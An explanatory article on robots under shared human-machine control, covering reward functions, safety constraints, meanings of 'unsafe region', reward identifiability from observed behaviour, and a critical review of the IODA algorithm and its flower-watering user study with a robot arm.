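# Safety constraints and reward functions for robots that users can steer into unsafe states

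## What does it mean for a user to drive a robot into an unsafe region?

In shared control, a person and a machine together determine what a robot does. It is used in assistive arms, remotely operated vehicles and partly automated cars. Engineers may train the machine's part by letting the robot practise one task, scoring each attempt, and keeping the behaviour that scores well. A robot trained this way can be very reliable at its own task and still behave oddly once a person steers it into a situation it did not practise.

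*Imagining In-distribution States* (Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues, 2024) describes a household case. Sally owns an assistive arm that carries cups of tea and coffee, and she has only ever seen it move them steadily to the right spot. To water her flowers, she tells the arm to carry a cup of water across the flower bed and turns its wrist herself so that the water pours out along the way. Her plan is sensible given what she has seen, but the arm was trained with a reward function that penalises spills, and she does not know what it will do when the cup tips. It may move erratically, as a real arm did in a trial with volunteers.

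### The vocabulary of a learned task

The *state*, s, is a list of numbers that describes the situation at one instant. For the arm, it might include the joint angles, the cup's position and tilt, and the cup's target location. An *action*, a, is the next command to the motors, such as a small movement along one axis or a small rotation of the wrist. A *policy*, π, is the rule that picks the action from the current state, a = π(s). The action produces a new state, s′ = f(s, a), and the cycle repeats until the cup reaches its target.

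The *reward function*, R(s, a), gives a numerical score for taking action a in state s. Sheidlower and colleagues trained their arm with a penalty for every time step the cup was not at its goal, a penalty for spilling (by turning the wrist too far or moving too fast), and a large bonus for reaching the goal. States, actions, the rule f and the reward function together make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the MDP is a simplification, since it assumes that the robot's observations reveal the full state of its environment. This assumption leaves out something important for Sally's arm, because no sensor detects that she wants the water on the flowers.

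*Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for finding a policy with a high expected total reward. From a starting state s₀, over n further steps, the quantity to maximise is

V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(sₙ, aₙ) ],

where E stands for the average over everything that may happen while the policy chooses the actions. That last condition matters here. States that good carrying never passes through have next to no weight in the average, so training does little to shape what the policy does in them. And the score belongs to training. Once engineers freeze the policy and install it, the arm no longer adds up rewards; it maps states to actions in whatever way earned high scores during practice.

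A *safety constraint* is a condition on states or actions that is separate from the score. A policy that maximizes a score may accept a small spill if arriving early adds enough to the total, but no gain in score can make up for breaking a constraint. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that derives constraints from common sense. A language model receives the names of the objects in the scene and of the object in the gripper, and returns rules. For a cup of water near a laptop, the rules are to keep the cup from passing above the laptop, to take care near it, and to limit the rotation of the gripper. If the gripper holds a dry sponge instead, the arm may pass over the laptop. A *safety filter*, a component that checks each proposed action and changes it if it would lead to failure, then enforces the rules on both learned policies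 and human operators. Sally's pour would break the rotation rule, because the rule depends on what the gripper holds and not on what she intends to do with it.

### Four ways of sharing the controls

How far Sally can push the arm depends on how she and the policy divide the controls. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes this division as "who controls what and when".

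Sally's case is *partitioned control*, in which the user sets some components of the action and the policy sets the others. The joint action is (u, r), where u is the user's part and r is the policy's, and the next state is s′ = f(s, (u, r)). For Sally, u is the roll of the wrist and r is the rest of the motion. Sheidlower and colleagues require that the user's and the policy's available actions overlap only in the zero action (doing nothing). Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, study a strict version in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One partner switches the main engine on or off, and the other fires the left thruster, the right thruster or neither, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 joint actions. Neither partner can land the craft alone or veto the other.

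Since the reward penalised turning the wrist too far, the policy evidently commanded the wrist during training along with everything else. Without a veto, the arm cannot level the cup once Sally takes over the wrist, because the policy's own wrist command no longer reaches the motor. Of any response to the tilt that the policy has learned, only the part that moves the cup about can still take effect. The policy also does not receive u as an input, so Sally's decision reaches it one step late, as a changed wrist angle in the next state. Simmons and colleagues add the partner's last executed action to what their agent observes, but an arm that learned to work alone has no such input.

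*Blending* mixes two commands for the same motor. Farhadi and colleagues give the usual formula as a weighted sum,

a = (1 − α) · a_user + α · a_robot,

with α between 0 (the user has full control) and 1 (the robot has). If Sally asks for 40 degrees per second of wrist rotation, the policy asks for none and α is 0.5, the wrist turns at 20. The weight may stay constant or vary, for instance with the distance to an obstacle or with the system's confidence in its guess about what the user wants. Readers who compare papers should check which party α belongs to: *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020), which blends a joypad's velocity commands with those of an obstacle-avoidance module, attaches α to the human.

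In *command following*, the user makes a request and the policy determines the whole action. For example, the user pushes a joystick forward to request a velocity, and the policy takes that velocity as part of its state and alone controls the motors. *Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning* (Reddy, 2018) describes a system that adds the user's input u to the state s and uses both in a learned estimate of future reward. The robot then executes the action closest to the user's suggestion among those whose estimated reward is close to the best available. In one test, a pilot flew a small drone to a landing pad while pointing its camera at an object that only the pilot knew about. The software had the pad's location, and the pilot and software together did better than either alone.

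*Overriding* replaces one party's action with the other's. A person may take control from a machine that misbehaves, and *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) extends the MDP to cover cases where the executed action differs from the one the policy specified. A machine may also overrule a person. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), people steered a robot arm by remote control as it lifted an open bag of sweets, and a safety filter corrected any motion that would have spilled the sweets.

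The boundaries between these forms are loose. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) treats switching control back and forth as a blend whose weight jumps between all and nothing. Real machines also combine forms. In the driving experiment of *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), participants overtook other vehicles without controlling the accelerator or brake, which is a partition. For steering, they either felt the automation's guiding forces on the wheel or traded control with the automation. Partitioned control differs from the other forms in how directly the user's input acts. Under strict partition, the wrist turns as Sally commands, whereas a blend can dilute her command and a command-following policy can reinterpret it.

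### Five meanings of "unsafe region"

Engineers use "unsafe" for several different sets of states, and Sally's tilted cup belongs to only some of them.

The *failure set* contains the states that count as harm. *Safety with Agency* (2025), on assisted car racing, defines it with a margin function g. A state x is a failure when g(x) < 0, and the designers choose g to be negative when the car leaves the track or touches another vehicle. People decide which states count as failures, but they can't always write the set as a formula. Nakamura and colleagues couldn't write one for spilled sweets, so they trained a classifier on examples labelled as safe or failed.

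Some states around the failure set look fine, but the robot can no longer avoid failure from them. If someone yanks the bottom of the open bag upwards, there is a moment when no sweet has left the bag yet, but no later movement of the arm will keep them in. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim et al., 2021) takes the exact definition from viability theory. A state is viable if at least one controller exists that keeps the system out of the failure set for all time; from any other state, the system fails within finite time. A rule that only requires the robot to stay out of the failure set at the next step is therefore too weak, because the robot may obey it until no permitted action remains.

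Shared control complicates that definition, since "at least one controller exists" implies that one controller operates everything. Suppose a driver steers a car while software works the pedals, and the car is in the wrong lane with traffic approaching. Swerving may still prevent a collision when braking cannot. The driver and software together may then still be able to avoid failure, but the software alone cannot if the driver holds the wheel straight. The *safe set* therefore has to mean the states from which the failure set can still be avoided indefinitely, given who controls what. Calculating that set is a separate and harder problem.

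An unsafe region can also mean the states that *the reward penalises*. The designers' formula determines which states these are, so a penalty reflects harm only to the extent that the formula does. States can also be penalised more or less heavily. The cup-carrying reward deducts points at every step before arrival, even when the cup is level, though nobody would call an unfinished delivery unsafe.

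A state is *out of distribution* when it is unlike the states the policy was trained on. The policy still returns an action there, but its training gives no assurance that the action is sensible, and the robot's designers often cannot tell without trying it.

Finally, a state may be *unfamiliar to the user*. Let D be the set of runs that Sally has watched. Sheidlower and colleagues assume that when the robot enters a state she has never seen, she expects it to do what it would do in the closest state she has seen. They also call states far from D "out of distribution", which can be confusing because D and the training data can differ a great deal. Training includes early mistakes that users never see, so a policy may be thoroughly trained in a situation that would astonish its user.

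Comparing Sally's cup with an arm that someone pushes towards a bystander's face shows how these meanings differ. Suppose that in the second case the user controls the arm's forward motion, the policy controls the rest, and the cup stays level throughout.

| Meaning of "unsafe" | Cup tilted over the flower bed | Arm pushed towards a face |
|---|---|---|
| In the failure set | No, if failure means harm | Yes, on contact |
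| Failure no longer avoidable | No | Yes, once the arm is too fast or too close to stop |
| Penalised by the reward | Yes, as a spill | Not as a danger: the reward has no term for people |
| Out of distribution | Largely | Possibly not: the arm's pose may be ordinary |
| Unfamiliar to the user | Yes | Possibly not: the arm may hand people cups every day |

The columns are nearly opposite. The harmless case triggers every indicator that depends on the robot's reward or on anyone's past experience. The dangerous case may trigger none of them, and if the state doesn't include the position of a face, the policy can't distinguish this case from a routine delivery. A designer who uses low reward as a proxy for danger will therefore stop Sally and let the arm keep moving towards the bystander.

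The entry is "largely" because the arm presumably spilled now and then during training. A robot can learn from a penalty only if it sometimes incurs it. But the arm would not have encountered a person holding its wrist turned all the way across a flower bed. The policy was trained to avoid spills and perhaps to end them, but not to carry on through a spill that somebody wants.

The "no" in the top row also depends on a decision about what counts as failure. Nakamura and colleagues reasonably put spilled sweets in the failure set, since nobody in their experiment wanted sweets on the table. If spilled water had been in the failure set, Sally's arm would have failed at the first drop. The water moves the same way in either case, so whether the spill is a failure depends on the purpose, which Reddy calls the user's private information.

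Once the cup tips, the arm could keep travelling, as Sally expects. It could instead stop moving along its path until the spill ends, a constraint that Sheidlower and colleagues tried as one variant. Stopping would be a good response if her hand had merely slipped on the controls. A filter like that of Brunke and colleagues would prevent the cup from tipping at all. The right choice depends on whether she turned the wrist by accident or on purpose, and the wrist angle is the same in both cases.

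It also leaves open who decides. Farhadi and colleagues make the human the leader of the team, with the power to correct or override the machine. *Safety with Agency* takes a wider view, treating the conditions under which a robot must operate safely as a kind of social contract between the operator, the public and policymakers. That fits the bystander, whose face is at risk but who has no control over the robot. It is much less clear why the public, or a designer who never thought of flowers, should have a say in where Sally pours her water.

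## How does not knowing the reward or constraints lead to failure?

Sally has to plan her pour without having seen the robot's reward function or constraints. Sheidlower and colleagues trace the problem to this lack of knowledge, because someone who has watched only successes may not know that her own input counts as a failure under either one. The failure then develops in steps.

1. Sally watches the arm deliver cups, and every run succeeds.
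2. She forms an expectation. Written as a function, W(s) is the state that she thinks will follow state s.
3. She makes a plan that depends on W, and takes over the wrist. The plan only works if the arm keeps travelling while she pours.
4. Her input u brings the arm into a state that none of the watched runs contained. Either the reward or a constraint favoured something other than travelling on from there, or the policy never learned what to do in such a state.
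5. The arm moves to f(s, (u, π(s))), which is a long way from W(s). Researchers who study cockpits and cars call this *automation surprise*: the machine does something that its user neither expected nor understands at that moment.
6. Sally corrects late, because she first has to work out what is happening, and perhaps wrongly, because W is still all she has to go on.

The failure depends on both the arm's behavior and Sally's ignorance of it. She could pour in short bursts if she knew that the arm stops when the cup tips, and her ignorance would not matter if the arm kept moving.

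### What the policy does off its usual route

The reward function scores every state, but the policy learns only from the states it visits during training. In any other state, its neural network chooses an action by extrapolating from the states it was trained on.

Extrapolation can fail even in states that any competent controller could handle. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) let one trained agent run a simulated robot, then handed control midway to another agent that had learned the same task separately. They took the handover points only from the first agent's most successful runs. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged body, agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm, failed 3.9% of the time when continuing their own runs and 81.6% of the time when taking over from each other. For SAC, the algorithm Sheidlower and colleagues used for their arm,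 the rates were 0.92% and 38.0%.

Judging by the recordings, agents seem to fail after a handover because they have never practised getting from another agent's posture back to their own. Each agent balances by holding its upper body in its own posture, and its states hardly overlap with those of other agents, even ones trained with the same algorithm. The failure rate depends heavily on the robot's body, though. On Ant, a four-legged robot that seldom falls over, no average failure rate exceeded 10%.

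Sally's situation is similar to the stranger's. She disturbs only one joint instead of the whole posture, which should be easier for the policy to handle, but she keeps hold of that joint, so the policy can't return to familiar states.

Failure can look like standing still instead of falling. In an early experiment from *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Witty, Lee and colleagues trained agents on Amidar, a video game in which the player scores by walking along each line of a grid for the first time while avoiding enemies. When they filled in a single line segment before the start, the agent's score fell by an order of magnitude, even though the change if anything brought it closer to finishing the level. In the worst conditions, the agent mostly stood still.

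Many algorithms learn, alongside the policy, an estimate of the score still to come, but a drop in that estimate seems to be an unreliable sign that the robot is in trouble. Lan and colleagues did find a drop for SAC agents on Humanoid. The estimate averaged about 590 in an agent's own states. In states taken from other agents, it averaged 305 where the agent survived and 103 where it went on to fail. But the last two averages have spreads of 182 and 136, so any threshold would misclassify many individual states. Witty and colleagues compared the estimate with the score the agent went on to get and found it too high in every kind of state away from the agent's usual play. The two results are compatible, because the estimate can fall and still be far too high.

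The cases above concern states where training left the policy's behaviour to chance. Sally may also trigger a thoroughly trained response that nobody has ever shown her. *Modifying RL Policies with Imagined Actions* (Sheidlower, Aronson and Short, 2023) describes an earlier version of her story, in which the arm has learned from its reward to stop travelling after a spill until the cup is upright. When Sally tips the cup, the arm stops and all the water lands on one flower. More training would not help her, because it would only make the arm stop more dependably.

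A policy trained without user interference had no reason to learn about it. Training with interference does not guarantee that a policy will learn to account for it either. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* shows that policies trained to maximise the reward they actually receive come to account for changes to their actions, while policies trained with Q-learning, another standard method, ignore them.

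### What watching cannot reveal

Sally could try to work out the arm's priorities from its behaviour. A small example shows why even a perfect observer may fail.

A robot must reach a goal on the far side of a forbidden zone. Each step adds a penalty of 1, and each step inside the zone adds a further penalty of p. The robot takes the route with the lowest total penalty. Without a user, it can take a 20-step detour or cross the zone in 12 steps. If a user who controls part of its motion moves it into the zone, it can either continue through the zone for 10 steps, or take 3 steps inside the zone to leave it and then 22 safe steps.

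| Start | Route | Cost | p = 2 | p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, alone | Detour | 20 | **20** | **20** |
| Outside, alone | Across the zone | 12(1 + p) | 36 | 48 |
| Inside, put there by the user | Onward | 10(1 + p) | **30** | 40 |
| Inside, put there by the user | Back out and round | 3(1 + p) + 22 | 31 | **34** |

The bold figures mark the robot's choice. When alone, the robot takes the detour whether the penalty p is 2 or 3. Inside the zone, it goes on if p is 2 and turns back if p is 3. A user who had only seen the robot act alone could not have known which it would do there.

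The robot takes the detour when 12(1 + p) is greater than 20, which is true when p is above 2/3. Solo runs reveal only whether p is above that threshold, however many the user watches. Inside the zone, the robot goes on if 10(1 + p) is less than 3(1 + p) + 22, which is true when p is below 15/7, or about 2.14. Designers might regard 2 and 2.2 as much the same setting, but the robot goes on at 2 and not at 2.2, and neither choice is a malfunction. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), a study of how well people predict robots in unseen environments, uses grid worlds with similar penalties, where a taxi robot loses one point for every action and extra points for driving through mud.

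Constraints can go unnoticed in the same way. If the arm never turns its wrist more than 10 degrees on a normal delivery, its runs will be identical whether the limit is 30 degrees or 60, so Sally won't learn which limit applies until she reaches it.

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal and found that it is large, a problem they called degeneracy. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes three sources of this problem. First, a reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any observation. Second, rescaling a reward, for instance by doubling every number, doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. Third, two substantively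 different rewards may both favour the observed behaviour, as with the two penalties.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless for Sally, because she needs to predict what the arm will do, not know the exact numbers in its reward function. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines two reward functions as equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every task, where each task adds a known reward to the unknown one. This holds only if the two functions differ by the same constant in every state. Penalties of 2 and 3 differ inside the zone but agree outside it, so they aren't equivalent, although one task alone can't reveal the difference.

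Another harmless kind is *potential shaping*, which assigns every state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is a discount on later rewards. With γ = 1, the additions along any route cancel except at its two ends, so all routes between the same two points gain or lose the same amount, and the robot's choice doesn't change.

Later work establishes how much ambiguity remains and which observations would remove it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a result that closely fits Sally's position. Even if an observer sees unlimited runs of an optimal policy, the reward in states the policy never visits remains "effectively unconstrained", except that it must not make leaving the visited states worthwhile. In the example, this exception requires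 p to exceed 2/3.

The theorem also allows cases where the user doesn't know about a bonus. Suppose p is 3 and there is a single bonus of 10 deep in the zone on the onward path. Without user steering, the robot still takes the detour, since crossing would reduce its reward by 48 − 10 = 38. Once a user has steered it into the zone, going on would reduce its reward by 30 and turning back by 34, so it goes on. Even a user who had learned the penalty, but not the bonus, would wrongly predict that the robot would turn back.

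A robot's mistakes would help reveal its reward. Skalse and colleagues show that if the robot took each available action at least occasionally, and took worse ones less often, unlimited runs would determine the reward in all reachable states, up to potential shaping and other changes that don't affect its behaviour in that environment. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions. With the environment fixed, only potential shaping and the reward of events that the policy produces with probability zero remain undetermined. This is little help to Sally, because her arm makes polished deliveries that show her few mistakes.

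Watching the robot in different surroundings is more promising. If the detour in the example is lengthened to 40 steps, a robot with p = 2 crosses the zone, at a cost of 36, while one with p = 3 still goes round, because crossing would cost 48. If p can only be 2 or 3, one run shows which it is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove more generally that, for policies with some randomness in their choices, behaviour in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a method for choosing which environments to watch, which reduces the number of demonstrations needed.

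These methods assume an observer who can arrange the environments and do the calculations. Shared control adds another problem. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward may depend on the next state, a reward learned under one set of dynamics can be essentially arbitrary wherever the dynamics change. A user's hand on the robot's wrist changes the dynamics, because the same command r from the policy now leads to a different next state.

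People probably don't reason this way anyway. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) showed online participants examples of a simulated self-driving car and then asked them which of four paths the car would take in a new situation. Much ordinary driving reveals little, because an aggressive car and a defensive one both hold their lane at the speed limit on an empty motorway. The number of examples had almost no correlation with how well people predicted the car's path (r = 0.03). People who had seen the car use only one of two strategies, such as merging in front of another car and never behind it, did worse than people who had seen neither. They tended to assume that the car would always do what they had seen.

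Huang and colleagues noticed this pattern while exploring their data, so it is tentative. If it also holds for robot arms, Sally's hundreds of smooth deliveries may leave her less prepared for the tipped cup than a newcomer. Even predicting whether a robot will succeed or fail is hard. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), a study of robots that run on large pre-trained models, participants predicted correctly 61.9% of the time when given the most useful kind of information the study offered.

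### Two agents outside their workspace

Sheidlower and colleagues showed the mismatch in a simple simulation. An agent moves on a flat plane and has learned to reach any goal point inside a marked workspace. Its reward at each step is −|p_agent − p_goal|, the negative of its distance from the goal. A simulated user then takes control of movement along the x-axis, while the policy still controls movement along the y-axis. The user wants to visit a subgoal outside the workspace before going to the main goal.

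The researchers trained two agents with SAC, partly because Lan and colleagues had found it comparatively robust in strange states. Both agents lost points for being outside the workspace, and one also lost points for any movement along the y-axis while outside. This extra penalty was meant to bring it back inside as fast as possible. The researchers recorded 1,000 runs of the optimal policies to represent what a user would have watched.

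Outside the workspace, the first agent moved erratically, and the user reached both the subgoal and the main goal only half the time. The second agent stopped moving along the y-axis, as it had been trained to do by its reward, so the user could steer it left and right but could not get it to the subgoals. The user reached all the subgoals only when an additional algorithm gave the policy a familiar state in place of the real one.

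The two reward functions are identical inside the workspace, so no one could use the solo runs to tell these agents apart, just as no one could use them to tell p = 2 from p = 3. Nothing in the 1,000 runs indicated that an agent might stop. In their later paper, Sheidlower and colleagues add that a user would probably expect the agent to continue along the y-axis towards the main goal.

The second agent's penalty was reasonable for an agent that controls both axes. But when a user who controls only the x-axis moves the agent sideways out of the workspace, the quick way back is also along the x-axis. The agent can't move itself along that axis, and it loses points for doing anything else, so it stalls. A user who sees it stall short of a subgoal will keep it outside and wait, or push further, which makes matters worse. To free it, the user would have to move it back into the workspace, away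 from the subgoal.

The simulated user was a controller that steered the x-axis perfectly. Because it had no expectations and could not be surprised, the simulation shows the mismatch but not how a person would cope with it.

### Surprise and late correction

Sheidlower and colleagues ran a study with 18 volunteers and a real robot arm. The volunteers first watched the arm carry a cup of beads to three places. They then controlled the roll of its wrist while it carried the cup along a flower bed with five containers, and tried to fill the containers evenly. Each attempt lasted at most a minute.

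With the original policy, turning the wrist made the arm move away from the volunteer and from the middle of the bed. Five of the 18 volunteers learned to use this by letting the arm carry the cup almost to the far end before turning the wrist, so that the arm poured on its way back across the bed. Most of the five needed nearly the whole minute to discover this. In a version where the arm stopped travelling while it spilled, many volunteers said they had figured it out after some trial and error.

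People can correct their expectations, and some do it ingeniously. But poured beads can't be put back in the cup, so a method discovered in the last few seconds comes too late to prevent most of the damage. Volunteers who reported less surprise also poured much more successfully. This correlation doesn't prove that surprise itself makes people pour badly, since an arm that moves off the bed would both surprise people and spill beads in the wrong place. The late corrections are more direct evidence that it does, because the volunteers who made them poured better once they knew what the arm would do.

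### Harm, a failed task and a refused request

"Failure" has so far covered outcomes that a designer would want to treat very differently.

*Harm* means that the robot enters the failure set. It may do so while following its reward perfectly, as with the bystander's face. With p = 3, for example, the robot in the forbidden zone turns back even if a person is standing close behind it. Harm can also occur when the task succeeds, as when Sally waters every flower evenly but ruins a laptop she had left among the pots.

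*Failure of the user's task* means she doesn't get what she wanted, even if nobody is otherwise worse off, as when all the water ends up on one flower. The robot's reward doesn't measure this because it has no term for flowers. Sheidlower and colleagues had to measure it separately, by weighing the beads in each container and adding up the shortfalls from an ideal 68 grams. Lan and colleagues instead counted runs that the simulator cut short, typically because the robot had fallen. A policy could do well on either measure and badly on the other.

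*Refusal of a harmless request* means that the robot declines to do something that would have hurt nobody. The second navigation agent refused to move along the y-axis, much as a filter that kept Sally's cup level would stop her from pouring. A refusal often ruins the user's task, but not always. Volunteers who understood the stopping arm could still water the flowers, only more slowly. The erratic arm was the worst for watering, even though it never refused a request.

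The distinction matters because fixing one kind of failure can cause another. Making the robot stop in every unfamiliar state would prevent much erratic motion, but it would also make the robot refuse many harmless requests. Removing the penalty for spills would let Sally pour, but it would weaken the arm's incentive to carry tea carefully. Even stopping isn't reliably safe when the user holds some of the controls. If the arm halts whenever it spills, and can't level the cup because the user is turning the wrist, the whole cup will empty onto whatever is underneath. Over a flower bed this would drown one flower, but hot tea would burn a hand in the way.

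## Can the policy stay within familiar behaviour while the user steers?

When a volunteer tipped the cup, the unaltered arm moved off the flower bed, and the stopping arm stood still while its cup emptied. Sheidlower and colleagues tried a third response, letting the arm carry on as it does on an ordinary delivery. Their algorithm, *IODA* (Imaginary Out-of-Distribution Actions), keeps the trained policy but changes the state it receives. Sally's arm would keep moving across the flowers because its policy would act on a state in which nobody has tipped the cup.

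### A model of what the user expects

The model builds on D, the runs Sally has watched, and W(s), the state she expects to follow s. If ŝ is the state in D nearest to s, the assumption that she expects nearest-state behaviour becomes

W(s) = f(s, (u, π(ŝ))).

The researchers express their aim as an inequality. The policy should act as if it were in ŝ whenever

d(W(s), f(s, (u, π(s)))) ≥ d(W(s), f(s, (u, π(ŝ)))),

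where d is a distance between two states. The left side is the gap between what Sally expects and what the arm would do if its policy received the true state. The right side is the gap if the policy received ŝ. Suppose the arm is 40 cm along the flower bed and she expects it to be at 41 cm next. If the true state would make it back up to 38 cm and the familiar state would make it move on to 41 cm, the gaps are 3 and 0, so the substitution helps.

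The robot can't check this inequality because it isn't given W. IODA instead takes the nearest-state assumption as true, which makes the right side zero by definition, so the inequality holds everywhere. The formula therefore offers no independent assurance that the robot will be predictable. Its predictability depends on whether people expect nearest-state behaviour and whether d ranks states by similarity as they would. Sheidlower and colleagues acknowledge that "closest" varies with the problem and the user.

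### IODA step by step

Before the robot runs, its designers collect D and train a detector on it. At every time step, the robot then does the following.

1. The detector checks whether the current state s is unfamiliar. In the simulated version, this was a Deep SVDD network, which learns to map familiar states close to one central point. A state that lands far from the centre counts as unfamiliar.
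2. If s is unfamiliar, the algorithm searches D for the nearest state, ŝ = argmin d(s, x) over all x in D. For d, the researchers used the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the coordinates. If s is familiar, ŝ is just s.
3. The policy computes its action from the imagined state, r = π(ŝ).
4. The robot reads the user's command u.
5. The arm executes both parts from where it really is, which gives the next state f(s, (u, r)).

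In a simple example, the state has two coordinates, the position along the bed in centimetres and the roll of the wrist in degrees. Ordinary deliveries pass through every position with at most 10 degrees of roll. Sally is holding the cup at (40, 70). The detector flags this state, and the policy instead receives the nearest familiar one, (40, 10), which is 60 away. Since the cup is almost level in that state, the policy commands another centimetre of travel and perhaps a small correction to the wrist. Sally controls the wrist, so the correction has no effect and the arm moves to (41, 70). The same thing happens at each position, so the cup pours as it crosses the bed. This substitution also let the simulated user in the navigation task reach every subgoal.

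The search has to finish within one control cycle, and Sheidlower and colleagues warn of delays if the distance calculation is slow. A false alarm from the detector usually does little harm, because the policy acts on a close neighbour of a state it could have handled. If the detector misses an unfamiliar state, the policy acts on it directly and the arm moves erratically again.

### Three versions of the arm in one trial

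The flower-watering study used a Kinova Gen3, a seven-joint arm. Before watching any deliveries, the volunteers practised for up to three minutes with an empty cup, moving the arm in three directions and rolling its wrist. Their task in the pour was to use as many beads as they could and spread them evenly.

Every volunteer used the unaltered arm, the stopping arm and IODA, in an order that the researchers fully counterbalanced. The underlying policy was the same each time. The measure of success was the *pour error*,

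φ = Σ max(68 − bᵢ, 0), summed over the five containers,

where bᵢ is the weight of beads in container i, in grams. A perfect pour scores 0 and an untouched flower bed scores 340. Filling one container and missing the other four scores 4 × 68 = 272. The formula ignores overfilling, because beads that overfill one container are already missing from another. After each attempt, volunteers rated on five-point scales how well the arm had matched their expectations and how much it had surprised them.

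Sheidlower and colleagues report the results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable if two conditions differ as if they do not. IODA matched expectations better than both the unaltered policy (Bayes factor above 10,000) and stopping (7.05). Stopping matched them better than the unaltered policy did (about 5.04). IODA also had lower pour error than the unaltered policy (again above 10,000), even though five of the 18 volunteers had found ways to work around the unaltered policy.

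IODA's advantage over stopping was much smaller. The Bayes factor for pour error was 2.97 (p ≈ 0.020), so someone who began undecided should end up about 75% confident that the two differ. IODA was clearly faster, but that follows from the design, since the stopping arm only travels between bursts of pouring. Most volunteers wanted to try again with whichever arm they had just used, partly because they thought they would do better knowing what to expect. A second attempt might have narrowed the gap between IODA and the stopping arm, since many volunteers had worked out how the stopping arm behaved by trial and error.

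The statistical evidence is also less certain than these figures imply. The researchers used independent-samples tests, which treat the scores as coming from different people, although each volunteer produced a score in every condition. If people who poured well with one arm also poured well with the others, these tests understate the evidence. For example, if a volunteer's scores in two conditions had a correlation of 0.5 and equal spreads, a paired test would have given a t-value 1.4 times as large. But practice would lower the correlation, because people who used IODA early tended to use the stopping arm later, with more experience. If the correlation were negative, the tests would overstate the evidence. Correcting for the three pairwise comparisons also lowers the usual threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, which the reported p-value of 0.020 just misses.

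The correlation between met expectations and good pouring seems to pool the three conditions, so it may reflect only the differences between them. As an invented example, suppose the conditions average 2, 3 and 4 for met expectations and 200, 130 and 60 g for pour error. Within each condition, the two scores are unrelated and have standard deviations of 0.8 and 40 g. The pooled correlation is still about −0.59. A correlation calculated within each condition would be a better test of whether surprise itself spoils the pour.

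The task suited IODA very well because it required the arm to keep moving along its usual path, which is roughly what IODA makes the arm do. Replaying a recording of one delivery while the volunteer turned the wrist might have worked just as well, but the study did not test this. It also did not test the idea of D very closely, because Sheidlower and colleagues trained the detector beforehand on runs of the policy, not on the deliveries each volunteer had watched.

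Finally, the researchers only weighed beads. They did not measure harm, and their set-up could not have shown whether IODA makes an arm more dangerous.

### A hand at ten centimetres

It could. Suppose engineers add a third coordinate to the state of Sally's arm, the distance to the nearest hand, and train the policy to slow down and stop as a hand gets close. In every delivery Sally has watched, people kept their hands at least 50 cm away. Now, while she is watering the flowers, a child reaches to within 10 cm of the cup.

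The true state is (40, 70, 10), with the hand 10 cm away. No state in D has a third coordinate below 50, so the nearest one is (40, 10, 50), and the policy receives a hand distance of 50 cm. The arm keeps moving at its normal speed. The policy receives the same 50 cm however close the hand comes, even at 5 cm.

The policy had learned in training to stop for hands at 10 cm, but Sally had never seen the arm do this. IODA suppresses the response because it is unfamiliar to her, which makes the arm less safe than it would be with the unaltered policy. This can happen even when Sally isn't steering, since the child's hand can trigger the detector by itself while the cup is level.

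The search can also distort coordinates that were familiar to begin with, because it minimises the total distance. Say the hand is at 60 cm, and the state lists lengths in metres and angles in degrees. Sally's cup is at (0.40, 70, 0.60), and D contains two candidates:

- (0.40, 9.5, 0.60), at a distance of 60.5
- (0.40, 10, 1.00), at a distance of 60 + 0.4 = 60.4

The second is nearer because, in these units, moving the hand 40 cm further away changes the computed distance less than rolling the wrist half a degree, so IODA would move the hand. Rescaling the coordinates would fix this example, but no scale helps when the hand is at 10 cm, because D contains nothing closer than 50 cm.

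A rule that stops the arm in any unfamiliar state would have done the opposite in response to the same alarm, and stopping would have been right here. Designers who want IODA's smooth pour could put a safety filter beneath it that uses the true state.

### Replacing only what the user changed

IODA could also replace less of the measured state. In the flower bed, Sally has made only the wrist angle unfamiliar. The algorithm could look up the nearest familiar state as before, but copy only the wrist angle from it and leave everything else as measured. The policy would then receive (40, 10, 10), a level cup with a hand right beside it, and would stop as it was trained to.

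Replacing only what the user changed handles the child's hand, but it fails when the user pushes the arm towards a bystander's face. The user has then changed the distance to the face, and replacing that coordinate would hide from the policy the danger that the narrower substitution was meant to keep. A better rule is never to replace a coordinate on which a safety constraint depends. Even this rule is hard to apply to the wrist, because its angle is harmless over flowers but may be the most important number in the state when the robot is holding a cup of hot tea over someone's hand.

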